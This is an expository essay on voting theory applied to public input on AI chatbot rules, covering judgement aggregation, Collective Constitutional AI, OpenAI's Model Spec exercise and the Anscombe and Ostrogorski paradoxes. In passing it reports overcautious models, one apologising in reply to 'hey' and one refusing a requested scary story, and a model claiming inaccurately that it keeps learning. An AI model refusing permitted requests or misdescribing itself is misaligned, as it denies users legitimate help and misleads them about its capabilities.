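Whoever writes the ballot can also change the result by splitting a proposition, even if no voter changes her mind. Suppose *r* is split into two versions, one for paracetamol and one for ibuprofen, and everyone gives the same answer to both. Each fails by 20 votes. Reversing both would now override margins totalling 40 votes, while reversing *q* would override a margin of only 30. YNNN therefore wins, and the assistant no longer has to answer either question.

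### How much agreement rules out a contradiction

Requiring larger majorities can prevent contradictions without giving any proposition priority. Suppose there are *k* rules, and more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of all voters accept each one. Then fewer than 1/*k* of voters reject each rule, so there are fewer rejections in total than voters. As in the earlier check on vote totals, at least one voter must accept all *k* rules. If her views are consistent, the rules can't contradict each other.

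List and Pettit include this *overlap bound* among the ways around their theorem. The required majority rises quickly:

| Number of rules | Share of voters each must exceed | Votes needed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 501 |
| 3 | 66.7% | 667 |
| 4 | 75% | 751 |
| 5 | 80% | 801 |
| 10 | 90% | 901 |
| 20 | 95% | 951 |
| 50 | 98% | 981 |

A share of exactly (*k* − 1)/*k* is not enough, because *k* equal groups could each reject a different rule. Among Priya, Tom and Lena, for example, two-thirds accept each of *p*, *q* and "not *r*", but nobody accepts all three. The shares must also be of all voters, including those who skipped a rule. If 95% of those who answered accept each of ten rules, but many people skipped some of them, there may be nobody who accepts all ten.

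Dietrich and List show that a long list may not need such a high threshold. The threshold depends on the size of the largest set of judgements that is contradictory as a whole but becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. If that size is *z*, any threshold above 1 − 1/*z* prevents contradictions. The set *p*, *q* and "not *r*" has three members, so more than two-thirds is enough, even if the ballot also has 20 unrelated rules. If rules clash only in pairs, like "never refuse a medical question" and "refuse medical questions from children", a simple majority is enough, because any two majorities share at least one voter. An organiser can use the lower threshold only if she has found all the logical clashes on the list. Otherwise, she has to base the threshold on the number of rules.

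A high threshold leaves some questions undecided. With 100 voters and a threshold of more than two-thirds, *p* passes with 75 votes, but neither side reaches 67 on *q* or *r*. The group has decided that the assistant must answer every lawful medical question, but not whether this question is one. List and Pettit warn that most groups could hardly decide anything if they insisted on near-unanimity.

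The organiser could fill these gaps by setting thresholds that always decide one way or the other. For 100 voters, Dietrich and List's conditions require the number of votes needed to pass *p*, to pass *q* and to defeat *r* to add up to more than 200. Setting each at 67 would work. Then *p* passes, *q* fails with only 65 votes, and *r* passes because only 60 people oppose it. The result is YNY: the assistant must answer every lawful medical question, this question isn't one, and the assistant must still answer it. These outcomes are consistent, but nobody voted for this combination. For the court, the only thresholds that work require the judges to be unanimous on the contract, the breach and liability, so a single judge could always clear the defendant.

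### When a system weighs rules against each other

A developer might object that rules for AI behaviour, unlike axioms, can be outweighed by stronger reasons. On this view, *p* means only that the assistant has a strong reason to answer medical questions. Then *p* and *q* no longer imply *r*, and YYN is a reasonable position, under which the assistant generally answers medical questions but may decline when someone asks about dangerous doses.

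This is a fair description of many existing rules, including the defaults in OpenAI's Model Spec. The contradiction remains for strict rules, such as one requiring the assistant to answer *every* lawful medical question. The ballot should therefore state whether each rule is strict or a consideration to weigh, since a voter might accept a rule in one form and reject it in the other.

Weighing removes the contradiction but doesn't settle what the assistant should do. Suppose the next user asks how much alcohol is dangerous with the same drug. The list gives the assistant a reason to answer, and the vote on *r* suggests a reason for caution, but the results don't show which is stronger. An and Du interpret constitutions for AI as judgement aggregation over principles and their applications, and ask whose principles a constitution contains, which conflicts arise and what breaks the ties. Whoever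 or whatever applies the list will have to decide what breaks the ties if the voters haven't.

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can matter. Language models proposed principles that might explain people's choices between two chatbot answers in three datasets, and the researchers selected up to 30 for each list. They then applied each list to new pairs of answers in several ways. In one, a model noted which answer each principle favoured, and the answer favoured by more principles won. In another, a model read the whole list and chose an answer itself. Given the same principles, these two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs on average, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

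The wording of individual principles was also open to interpretation. When two different models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73% of the time, compared with about 81% within a single model. The researchers then removed weak principles and rewrote marginal ones more clearly, and as a result agreement between the two methods of applying a list rose to 78%.

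These figures may not carry over to a list that the public has approved. The principles were models' guesses at the reasons for people's choices, and most of the six models tested were small or fairly old. Clifford and colleagues also note that disagreement between two methods doesn't show that either is wrong. But their results support their main point, that a list of principles is not yet a rule for making decisions, because the choice between two plausible ways of applying a list changed about one answer in four.

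Voters could do more of the weighing themselves. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes that participants first choose principles and then use them to decide sample cases. The organiser would show cases involving several principles to people who had chosen different ones. If many of them reached the same answer, the group could adopt it without agreeing on the reason, which the proposal calls an "incompletely theorized agreement". Tom and Lena already have one, since both reject *r* but disagree about *p* and *q*. For the assistant, the cases might include a parent whose child has swallowed some tablets, a nurse checking a dose, and someone who has just written that he wants to die.

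*Alignment as Jurisprudence* acknowledges that the proposal still needs testing. Decisions on cases would reduce the guesswork for similar questions, but they could also contradict the approved principles, just as the vote on *r* contradicted those on *p* and *q*. The organiser would have to decide in advance whether the case or the principle takes precedence.

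## Public-input exercises compared with a single election

The methods described so far assume that one electorate votes once on a fixed list of rules, and that the winning rules take effect. Public-input exercises on AI usually work differently. The best documented is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that promotes public input into AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals, and the researchers trained a model on the rules with the broadest support. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) say they believe this model was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public. The model is long out of date, but the researchers published their data and explained most of their decisions, so readers can follow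 the exercise from the sample to the finished model.

### Who took part and who wrote the rules

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the country's population by age, gender, income and geography. An election counts only the views of people who vote, while a sample can include people who would never turn out to vote on chatbot rules. But a sample represents only the population the organiser chose, which here excluded everyone outside the US.

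For Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Huang and colleagues admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news articles about it. They report that people in pilots without this filter were confused and submitted off-topic statements. They assume that the filter didn't bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by early 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT was not enough to pass the filter, so it probably removed many people who will have to deal with chatbots but take little interest in them.

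Participants voted through Polis, an open-source platform where people answer "agree", "disagree" or "pass" to short statements and can add their own. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start the process, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution, and participants submitted 1,127 more. The Collective Intelligence Project removed or rewrote statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275.

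Some of these decisions affected what the remaining statements meant. For example, the moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. This was reasonable, but it ruled out reporting for everybody. Anyone who would have accepted a more permissive chatbot only if it reported crimes had no way to know, while voting, that it wouldn't.

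Unlike a fixed ballot, an open list lets participants raise matters that the developer overlooked. The public's list included a principle about adapting to people with disabilities, which had no close match in Anthropic's constitution. But an open list keeps growing while people vote, which causes problems when rules are linked. The organiser can't run an if-then pilot on statements that nobody has written yet, and early participants can't take account of statements added later.

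### Partial ballots

Participants didn't have to vote on all 275 statements, but they had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement of their own. They cast 38,252 votes in total. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people would average 38. An average of 34 would require about 1,125 voters, so that average may include participants whom the researchers later removed.

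Huang and colleagues don't report how many people judged the same two or three statements. The following estimate is not theirs, and it assumes that everyone cast the same number of votes and that the votes were spread evenly over the statements. With 34 votes each, the chance that a given person judged a particular pair of statements is

(34/275) × (33/274) = 1.5%

At that rate, about 15 of 1,002 people would be expected to have judged both statements. For a particular group of three statements, the chance is also multiplied by 32/273, so the expected number who judged all three falls to about 2.

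| | With 34 votes each | With 38 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| People who judged a given statement | 124 | 139 |
| People who judged a given pair | 15 | 19 |
| People who judged a given group of three | 2 | 3 |

The true numbers varied from pair to pair. Polis chooses which statements to show each person, early statements had more time to collect votes, and a few people who voted on hundreds of statements would raise every count. If some of the 38,252 votes went to statements that moderators later removed, the counts would be lower. But the estimate is good enough to show that the votes can't be used to measure support for most combinations. With 15 people, a measured share has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. With two or three people, there are fewer ballots than the eight possible combinations.

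An organiser can do much better without collecting more votes by making sure that everyone who sees one rule from a suspected group also sees the others. The same 34 votes per person would then give about 124 complete answers for each group of three. These answers would still show only people's favourite combinations, so the organiser would need if-then questions to learn more.

### Group-aware consensus

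The researchers didn't adopt every statement that a majority supported. Polis first maps participants by how they voted, so that people with similar votes are close together, and then divides the map into opinion groups. In 2023 it found two. *Group-aware consensus* is a score for each statement, found by multiplying the rates of agreement within the groups:

*score* = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

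Each additional group adds another share to multiply. Passing lowers the score as much as disagreeing, because only votes to agree count towards a group's share.

Suppose one group contains 80% of the participants and the other 20%. If 98% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one accept a statement, it has 88% support overall but scores only 0.49. A statement that 86% of each group accepts has slightly less support overall but scores 0.74. Huang and colleagues chose the method to help protect smaller groups from what they call the "tyranny of the majority", and it works in this respect. No share can exceed 100%, so a statement that scores 0.723 must have at least 72.3% agreement in every group, however small.

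The protection covers only groups that Polis detects. People with a particular disability might vote like everyone else on most statements and so never form a group of their own. The score also depends on the number of groups. If 85% of every group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.72 with two groups but only 0.52 with four. An organiser therefore can't reuse a threshold from one exercise in another.

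#### Where the threshold came from

The scores of the 275 statements ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, which put the threshold at 0.723. They matched the number because they had not changed the training method and thought it was more likely to work on a list of similar length and density. They also acknowledge that there was no "true" threshold.

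The threshold is close to the median, so many statements must have scored just above or just below it. If a statement received 130 votes, split equally between two groups, chance could move a score near the threshold by about 0.1 in either direction. Some of these statements probably got into the constitution, or were left out, because of who happened to see them.

#### Seven popular rules with no common supporter

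A score of 0.723 corresponds to about 85% agreement in each of two equally favourable groups, since 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.723. If 15% of participants don't agree with any given rule, the shares for seven rules add up to 105%, so it could be that nobody supported all seven. With six rules, at least 10% would have supported them all. Neither calculation is from Huang and colleagues.

In the worst case, no one supports all seven rules, even though each has 85% support. If the same 15% of people rejected every rule, 85% would support the whole set. If opinions on the rules were unrelated, 32% would. We can't tell from the votes which figure is closest to the truth, because so few people voted on all seven statements. By the overlap bound, each of 75 rules would need more than 98.7% agreement to guarantee that at least one person supports them all. Even the highest-scoring statement, at 0.96,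 had only about 98% agreement, assuming both groups agreed with it equally.

A longer version of the three-cautions example could produce the worst case. Suppose everyone wants six of seven cautions but thinks all seven together would make the assistant useless. In each opinion group, equal numbers of people leave out each caution. Every caution then has 86% agreement in both groups and scores 0.73, so all seven pass and everyone gets the combination they wanted to avoid.

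Group-aware consensus can also be too strict. If Polis had put groups A, B and C from the original example into separate opinion groups, each caution would have scored zero, because one group unanimously opposes it. The developer would have avoided YYY but adopted NNN, which all 100 voters rank seventh out of eight. Group-aware consensus protects each group from statements it dislikes, but it scores each statement separately, just as separate majority voting does.

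### Editing after the vote

Voters in a referendum see the final wording, but in the 2023 exercise the researchers rewrote the statements after the vote, and they describe no further vote on the new text.

They first merged similar statements, partly so that an idea wouldn't gain extra weight just because several people had submitted it. Three people worked separately and then resolved their differences. For example, they combined "The AI should encourage the common good between humans" with a statement about peaceful dialogue and another about helping communities flourish. A person who agreed with the first might have doubted the others. If 85% of people agree with each of three statements, as few as 55% may agree with all three, so a merged principle can have much less support than any of its parts.

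Anthropic says its team debated whether to merge duplicate statements, since keeping them might have represented majority opinion better, and wasn't sure it had made the right choice. Readers can check most of the merges in a published table, but the row for the principle on accepting different types of people appears to list the wrong statements.

The researchers then turned each statement into an instruction for training. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They tried to change as little as possible, but a voter who wants an AI to be respectful doesn't necessarily want the most respectful answer every time. The change also creates conflicts, because the most concise answer is rarely the most balanced one, even though an answer can easily be both concise and balanced.

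### Principles that pull against each other

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists all 75 principles in the finished set. The table shows some that conflict, with invented requests that would reveal the conflict.

| Principle | Conflicting principle | A request that would bring out the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 72: go along with questions "without filter" | 66: give no advice on unlawful acts | How to get into a neighbour's locked shed |
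| 75: respect human autonomy | 32: don't allow harm through inaction | How to fast for ten days |
| 31: be as helpful as possible | 68: avoid giving information without high confidence | Whether two rarely combined drugs are safe together |
| 17: be clear and concise | 23: reflect all sides of a situation | Who was to blame for a war |
| 61: be as creative as possible | 52: be as little scary as possible | A ghost story |

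None of these pairs is a formal contradiction, because most of the principles only compare two answers in one respect, but the paired principles are still linked in practice. Three principles on the list also closely resemble the three cautions. Principle 13 favours asking for clarification, principle 37 favours sending users to other sources, and principle 73 favours admitting that the AI doesn't have definite answers. Someone who asked whether she could take ibuprofen for a cold might get all three responses, although principle 56 favours the more convenient answer.

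Merging did not address these conflicts, because the researchers merged similar statements and the conflicts are mostly between statements on different subjects. Group-aware consensus did remove one obvious clash, between an opening statement that put the common good above individual preferences and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed because the opinion groups disagreed about them. The constitution therefore doesn't generally rank one above the other, but it includes the common good in principle 45 and autonomy in principle 75, so the two can still conflict in particular cases.

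Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't address trade-offs between principles. They included each principle independently and left the model to balance them. They write that future work will need much more human input on these trade-offs.

### How training weighs the principles

Anthropic used a method called Constitutional AI. For each prompt in a database, a grader model selects whichever of two possible answers better fits a principle. These selections train a preference model, which serves the same purpose as a reward model trained on human annotations. When two principles favour different answers, the preference model is trained on conflicting examples, and its scores reflect some balance between them.

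That balance depends on things nobody voted on, such as how often an idea appears in the list. Even after merging, five of the 75 principles mention honesty or truth, and only one mentions disabilities. If training uses every principle equally often, honesty gets about five times as many chances to influence the result as disabilities do. A rule that barely passed also counts as much as the most popular one. Huang and colleagues considered weighting the principles by their consensus scores, but didn't do so.

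The choice of prompts also influences the result. The researchers used the same prompt database for both constitutions, which Anthropic says was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts. A rule could therefore win the vote and have almost no effect on the model.

The developers also adjusted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness themselves. Their first models were so cautious that one answered "hey" by apologising for its previous responses, so Anthropic reduced the weight of the harmlessness data until human evaluators found the models better balanced. The correction was sensible, but it settled one of the most important trade-offs in the system without the participants' input.

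#### The finished model

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The public model scored 72.3% on a test of general knowledge and language, and the Anthropic model scored 72.4%. On school mathematics, they scored 85.6% and 85.2% respectively. The public model showed less bias than the other on all nine social dimensions of a test of reliance on stereotypes.

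People who compared the models found them about equally helpful. Anthropic reported no significant difference in harmlessness in 2023, but in 2024 Huang and colleagues reported a barely significant advantage for the model trained on Anthropic's constitution, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. The public model's answers to opinion surveys were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every US political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give opinions.

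These results show that a model can learn from public principles without becoming noticeably less capable. The researchers had no way to measure directly whether the model follows the principles, so the results don't establish that it does. They also trained only one model for each constitution, which makes it hard to know how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

Some individual answers suggest how conflicts turned out. When both models were asked for "a very scary story about death", the public model refused and the other model wrote one. The researchers link the refusal to the principle against scary responses. But people who agreed that an AI shouldn't be scary may have been thinking of threatening chatbots, and many would probably make an exception for someone who asks for a ghost story.

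The public model also claimed that it was designed to "continuously learn and improve", whereas the other model said it could not learn from new experiences. The public's list favours responses that indicate learning from mistakes (principle 63), and that principle seems to have outweighed the ones on honesty here. The researchers chose prompts to bring out differences between the models, so these examples don't show how common such differences were.

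### OpenAI's exercise and what has followed

OpenAI's 2025 exercise had a similar number of participants, but they judged answers instead of rules. The table compares both exercises with a state referendum.

| | State referendum | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's 2025 exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Voters who turn out | 1,002 screened US adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English |
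| What they judge | Fixed propositions | Statements from participants and researchers | Four answers to each prompt |
| How much each person judges | The whole ballot, apart from skipped questions | About 34 to 38 of 275 statements | 5 to 20 prompts |
| Who writes the final rules | The proposers, before the vote | Researchers, after the vote | Researchers and a reasoning model, after the rankings |
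| What the result does | Takes effect | Trains a research model | Goes to an internal review |

OpenAI compared people's rankings with those of a reasoning model told to apply the Model Spec, and found about 80% agreement. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and models then proposed changes to bring the Spec closer to people's preferences. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. It was less likely to accept changes to higher-authority rules.

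Ranking complete answers is useful when rules are linked, because people who rank several answers show something about how they rank combinations. For example, an answer that includes a warning but no referral is an instance of YNN or YYN. OpenAI lost some of this information when it converted the rankings into general rules. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it acknowledges that inferring a general rule from opinions about particular conversations is "not an exact science".

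In a follow-up on the same data, OpenAI explains that participants also rated six separate criteria for a good answer to each prompt, from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). Such ratings record strength of feeling, so they could allow three rules to pass that would each fail by two to one in a yes-or-no vote, even though everyone would rather have all three than none. If each voter rated the rule she wants at 9 and the other two at −2, all three would have positive totals. However, ratings don't solve the problem of links, because a person can't rate a warning differently depending on whether the answer includes a referral.

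#### Advice and repetition

Both exercises were advisory. While Anthropic was testing the public constitution, Claude still relied on one that employees had curated. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article about Anthropic's later constitution, objects to this kind of arrangement. The article summarizes that constitution's position on who decides as "Anthropic decides", and warns that such a thorough text can appear to settle questions that should stay open to public debate.

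An advisory result lets the developer repair a bad combination of rules before it does harm. But the developer can use a real conflict as an excuse to drop rules it never liked. Publishing the original votes, every edit and the reasons for each rejection would make this easier to detect.

Developers can also repeat an exercise, and OpenAI calls its 2025 work a first iteration. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions earlier pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company is investing in more public feedback of this kind. Microsoft's 2026 consultation also gave the public a say, but not a vote on separate rules.

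Repeated exercises resemble sequential voting, because later participants can see which rules already exist. If the first exercise had adopted the warning and the clarifying question, participants in the second could reject the referral knowing that the assistant already had two cautions. But each exercise usually has a new sample, so different people choose the later rules. Rules that happen to be considered early also gain an advantage, as in any sequence.

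### Stakeholder weights and separate panels

An election normally gives everyone one vote, but a rule may affect some people much more than others. For example, rules on medication doses matter more to people who take several medicines. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that stakeholders help make decisions throughout an AI system's development, from whether to build it to how it behaves in use. A *stakeholder* is anyone the system affects, whether or not they use it, so the term can cover the whole public. Bachmann and colleagues exclude the developer because it has the final decision anyway.

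Bachmann and colleagues suggest that different stakeholder groups may deserve different weights, and that the weights may need to vary by decision. This conflicts with anonymity, one of the conditions in List and Pettit's theorem. They doubt that the condition is always appropriate here, and point out that a system that ignores everyone also treats everyone equally. They want the public to set the weights democratically, perhaps through a council with expert advisers, to stop developers from choosing weights that suit them.

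Weighting votes changes who has influence, but it doesn't account for links between rules. In the three-cautions example, suppose the 25 members of group C are the patients most affected and their votes count double. The warning then passes by 75 to 50, the clarifying question by 90 to 35 and the referral by 85 to 40. The result is still YYY, everyone's last choice. If group C's votes counted more than triple, it would have a majority by itself and get its favourite, NYY.

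#### One panel for each rule

An organiser could instead ask a different panel of stakeholders to decide each rule. In an invented example, pharmacists decide whether the assistant gives medication doses (rule 1), and parents decide whether it checks the user's age (rule 2). Every member of both panels has the same order as Dana:

YY > NN > NY > YN

The panels meet on the same day without consulting each other. The pharmacists don't know whether the age check will pass. Voting yes could lead to doses without a check, which they consider the worst result, so they vote no. The parents expect doses to pass and vote for the check. The assistant ends up with an age check and no doses, which is everyone's third choice, even though they all agree on the best combination.

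The organiser could have prevented this by asking the parents to decide first and announcing the result. The pharmacists would then have approved doses.

Announcing results doesn't help if each panel wants its own rule whatever the other decides. Suppose a patient-safety panel decides whether to add a warning to every answer about medicines (rule 1), and a doctors' panel decides whether every such answer should advise the user to see a doctor (rule 2):

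- Patient-safety panel: YN > NN > YY > NY
- Doctors' panel: NY > NN > YY > YN

Each panel approves its own rule, so both rules pass (YY), although both panels would prefer that neither did (NN). Neither panel can improve the result alone, because dropping only its own rule would give it its last choice. The panels need a joint meeting with authority over both rules, where each can agree to give up its rule if the other does too. An if-then test would not have flagged the two rules, because each panel's preference on one rule does not depend on the outcome of the other. Before dividing rules between panels, the organiser should also ask each panel how it ranks the combinations.

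### A constitution as a multi-winner election

Bachmann and colleagues criticise the 2023 exercise because it "provides no formal guarantees" and doesn't use established results from the study of voting. They suggest treating the choice of a constitution as a *multi-winner election*, in which voters choose a fixed number of winners from a longer list, as when electing a committee. The candidates are principles, and the winners together form the constitution.

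Researchers have developed many multi-winner methods that represent groups in proportion to their size. Suppose there is room for ten principles, and 70 people approve one set of ten while the other 30 approve a completely different ten. Choosing the principles with the most votes would give all ten places to the majority. Under group-aware consensus, every principle would score zero if the two sides formed separate opinion groups. A proportional method would choose seven principles from the first set and three from the second.

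The criticism is right about the constitution as a whole, but group-aware consensus guarantees a minimum level of agreement in each opinion group for any single statement. The designers wanted common ground, and a principle that only 30% of people support would not qualify. A list that every group broadly accepts may also be easier to defend to the public than one that gives each group some principles the others dislike.

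The guarantee is weaker in practice because it depends on shares estimated from partial ballots. Polis also draws its opinion groups from people's votes, so it is hard to rule out that agreeing with a statement could lower its score by changing the groups. Such cases are relevant to one of the standards Bachmann and colleagues propose, that taking part should never give a person a worse result than staying away. They suggest counting how often a system breaks it.

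They also suggest checking whether stakeholders would have preferred the result without their input. For the 2023 exercise, this would mean asking the participants to compare the public model with the one trained on Anthropic's constitution. The comparisons Huang and colleagues published came from separately recruited, paid raters.

The designers had practical reasons for their choices, and they presented the work as an experiment. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* explains that written principles make it easier for the public to influence and understand a model's behaviour than other training methods do. Anthropic argues in a December 2023 policy memo that public input can reveal blind spots, and the principle on disabilities supports this. Polis also required little effort from participants, who responded to one short statement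 at a time. Bachmann and colleagues propose a framework for future work and haven't tested it with stakeholders.

Multi-winner methods would not automatically solve the problem of linked rules either. In most of them, voters approve or rank candidates, and the method then selects a set without checking whether its members work well together. A proportional method might even produce more conflicts than group-aware consensus. In 2023 it could have selected both of the clashing statements about the common good and individual liberty, since each had support from some participants. With both in the constitution, the model would have had to choose between them.

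## Asking voters to accept or reject the finished list

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asked participants whether they would accept the resulting rules. An organiser can ask this in a *ratification vote*, in which people accept or reject the whole list at once. Such a vote can reveal failures that don't show in the earlier ballots. The 100 voters in the three-cautions example would all reject YYY in favour of having no cautions. The second electorate, which cast identical ballots but ranked YYY second, would all accept it.

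The ballot has to state what happens if the list fails. Otherwise some voters will take "no" to mean having no rules, and others will take it to mean keeping the developer's existing constitution or voting again. How much an acceptance means also depends on the alternative. The first electorate prefers six of the eight combinations to having no cautions, so even NNY, which nobody ranks above fifth, would pass by 100 to 0 if the alternative were no cautions. A developer could therefore get a mediocre list approved by offering a worse alternative. The fairest alternative is usually the text the developer would otherwise use.

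### Winning every rule and losing the vote

A list can fail a ratification vote even when no voter has dependent preferences. Suppose five people vote on three unrelated rules for a chatbot: swear if the user asks it to (rule 1), give its own opinion on political questions (rule 2), and recommend particular brands (rule 3).

| Voter | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Answers matching YYY | Answers matching NNN |
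|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | 0 |

Each rule passes by 3 votes to 2, so the list is YYY. The organiser then holds a ratification vote between this list and no rules (NNN). If each voter chooses the list that matches more of their answers, the first three voters choose NNN, and YYY loses by 3 votes to 2.

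This is *Anscombe's paradox*, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described in 1976. A majority of voters can be on the losing side of most questions, even though a majority decides each one. In the example, nine of the 15 answers match the result, but voters 4 and 5 gave six of those nine.

The result could change if these voters cared more about some rules than others. For example, if each of the first three voters cared more about the rule she wants than about the other two together, YYY would pass unanimously. The ballots would be the same in both cases, so an organiser can't use them to predict the ratification vote.

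### Losing to a different alternative

In Ostrogorski's paradox, the list that wins rule by rule loses to some other list. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) treats Anscombe's paradox as the special case in which the other list is the opposite on every rule.

Adding two rules that all five voters want, such as "admit uncertainty" and "protect users' personal data", shows the difference. The ballots are now YNNYY, NYNYY, NNYYY, YYYYY and YYYYY, and the winning list is YYYYY. It beats NNNNN by 5 to 0, because even the first three voters agree with three of its five answers, so Anscombe's paradox doesn't occur. But YYYYY loses to NNNYY by 3 to 2, because those two lists differ only on the original three rules and the voters split as before.

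An organiser could use this to get disputed rules ratified. The three disputed rules pass unanimously when bundled with two popular ones, although a majority would rather drop all three. A fair ratification vote on a long list should therefore also offer a version without the most closely contested rules.

Baharav and colleagues prove that working out whether any list would beat the winner is computationally hard in general. For ten rules, a computer can compare the winner with the other 1,023 combinations. For 75 rules there are more than 10²² combinations, too many to check this way. Baharav and colleagues see an advantage in this difficulty, since opponents of the list would also struggle to find one that defeats it. But opponents who know which rules passed narrowly could start their search with those rules.

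### The three-quarters rule

*Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths* (Wagner, 1983) shows that if the winning side averages at least 75% of the vote across the rules, a majority of voters can't be on the losing side of most of them, which is the outcome known as Anscombe's paradox.

In a table with a row for each of *n* voters and a column for each of *k* rules, a tick marks every cell where the voter agrees with the result.

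- Count by columns. The share of ticks in each column is the size of the majority on that rule. If the majorities average at least 75%, at least three-quarters of all the cells have ticks.
- Count by rows. Suppose the list loses to its opposite. Then the share of voters who agree with it on more than half of the rules, *s*, must be less than one half. Each of these voters has at most *k* ticks, and everyone else has at most *k*/2. The share of cells with ticks is therefore at most *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = (1 + *s*)/2, which is less than three-quarters.

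The two counts contradict each other, so the list can't lose to its opposite.

The majorities in the five-voter example average only 60%, so the rule gives no guarantee there. With the two popular rules added, the average is 76%, which guarantees that YYYYY won't lose to NNNNN. On a list of three rules, an average of two-thirds is enough, because anyone who agrees with fewer than half of the results agrees with at most one.

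The average doesn't protect a list against other alternatives, as the loss to NNNYY shows. To get that protection, Baharav and colleagues require *every* rule to pass with at least 75%. Voters compare two lists only on the rules where the lists differ. The majorities on those rules also average at least 75%, so the same proof shows that the winning list doesn't lose.

Smaller majorities can be safe if opinions follow a simple pattern. Laffond and Lainé showed that no list can beat the winner when the rules can be put in a *single-switch* order, where each voter says yes up to some point and no after it, or the reverse. The organiser may reword some rules as their negatives to create such an order. Rules that allow increasingly graphic content might fit, since most people would accept everything up to their own limit. Baharav and colleagues give a fast test for the pattern and show that any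 set of ballots without it contains one of two small counterexamples, possibly with some answers reversed. One is the set YNN, NYN, NNY and YYY, the four different ballots in the five-voter example.

All these guarantees assume that voters judge a list by how many of its rules they agree with, so they fail when rules are linked. In the earlier example with seven cautions, each caution had 86% support, but everyone thought all seven together would make the assistant useless. That list easily meets the three-quarters condition, but every voter would reject it.

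### When some rules matter more than others

Baharav and colleagues extend Wagner's rule to voters who give the topics different weights. Suppose each voter divides 100 points among the rules by how much each matters to her. She supports a list if it matches her answers on rules worth more than 50 of her points, and opposes it if those rules are worth less than 50. If at least 75% of all the points belong to winning answers, the list can't lose to its opposite. The proof is the same, with points in place of ticks.

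For example, suppose each of the first three voters gives 60 points to the rule she wants and 20 to each of the other two rules. YYY then matches 60 points from each of them and 100 from each of the other two voters, for a total of 380 out of 500, or 76%. The list is safe, and all five voters support it.

In this model, points also decide which answer wins on each rule, so the winning list can fail a ratification vote in which everyone has one vote. Suppose two people want rule 1 and give it 90 of their 100 points each, while three people oppose it and give it 55 each. Everyone wants rule 2. Rule 1 passes by 180 points to 165, but every voter gave it more than half of their points, so any list that includes it loses by 3 votes to 2. To get a list ratified, the organiser would have to reverse the result on rule 1, which carries 69% of all the points. Baharav and colleagues construct cases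 in which this share gets as close to 100% as one likes. If all voters share the same weights, however, there is always a list that keeps results worth more than half of the total weight and isn't opposed by more people than support it.

### Finding a list that survives

Suppose voters do count every rule equally and reject a list. *The Price of Majority Support* (Fritsch and Wattenhofer, 2022) shows that there is always a list that has majority support and keeps more than half of the majority decisions on individual rules. With ten rules, the organiser can always keep at least six of those decisions.

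No stronger guarantee is possible. For example, nine of 19 voters might want all ten rules, while the other ten voters each want only one, and each a different one. Every rule passes by 10 to 9, but those ten voters would reject any list that kept seven or more rules.

*Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2023) gives a practical method for finding a list that meets the guarantee. It also proves that it is computationally hard to work out whether a particular electorate would accept a list with fewer changes. This difficulty matters mainly for long lists, because an organiser with ten rules can test every combination.

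Making fewer changes to a rejected list isn't always better. In an example from Fritsch's paper, nine people vote on seven topics. Four want all seven, one wants only the first three, two want only the fourth and fifth, and two want only the sixth and seventh. Every topic wins a majority, but the full list loses 5 to 4. The table compares two ways to repair the list.

| Change | Majorities overruled | Vote on the new list | Answers matching the new list, out of 63 |
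|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Loses 4–5 | 39 |
| Drop topic 7 | One of 6–3 | Wins 5–4 | 36 |
| Drop topics 1 and 2 | Two of 5–4 | Wins 8–1 | 37 |

Dropping two narrow winners pleases far more people than dropping one popular topic.

Every repaired list loses to some other list. If a list reverses a majority decision, it loses to the same list with that decision restored, because the two differ only on a rule the majority has already decided. In the five-voter example, dropping rule 3 gives YYN, which beats NNN by 2 to 1, with two voters indifferent. But YYN loses to YYY by 3 to 2, and YYY loses to NNN by the same margin. A developer that adopts YYN will have to explain why it left out a rule that most voters wanted.

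### What a rejection means

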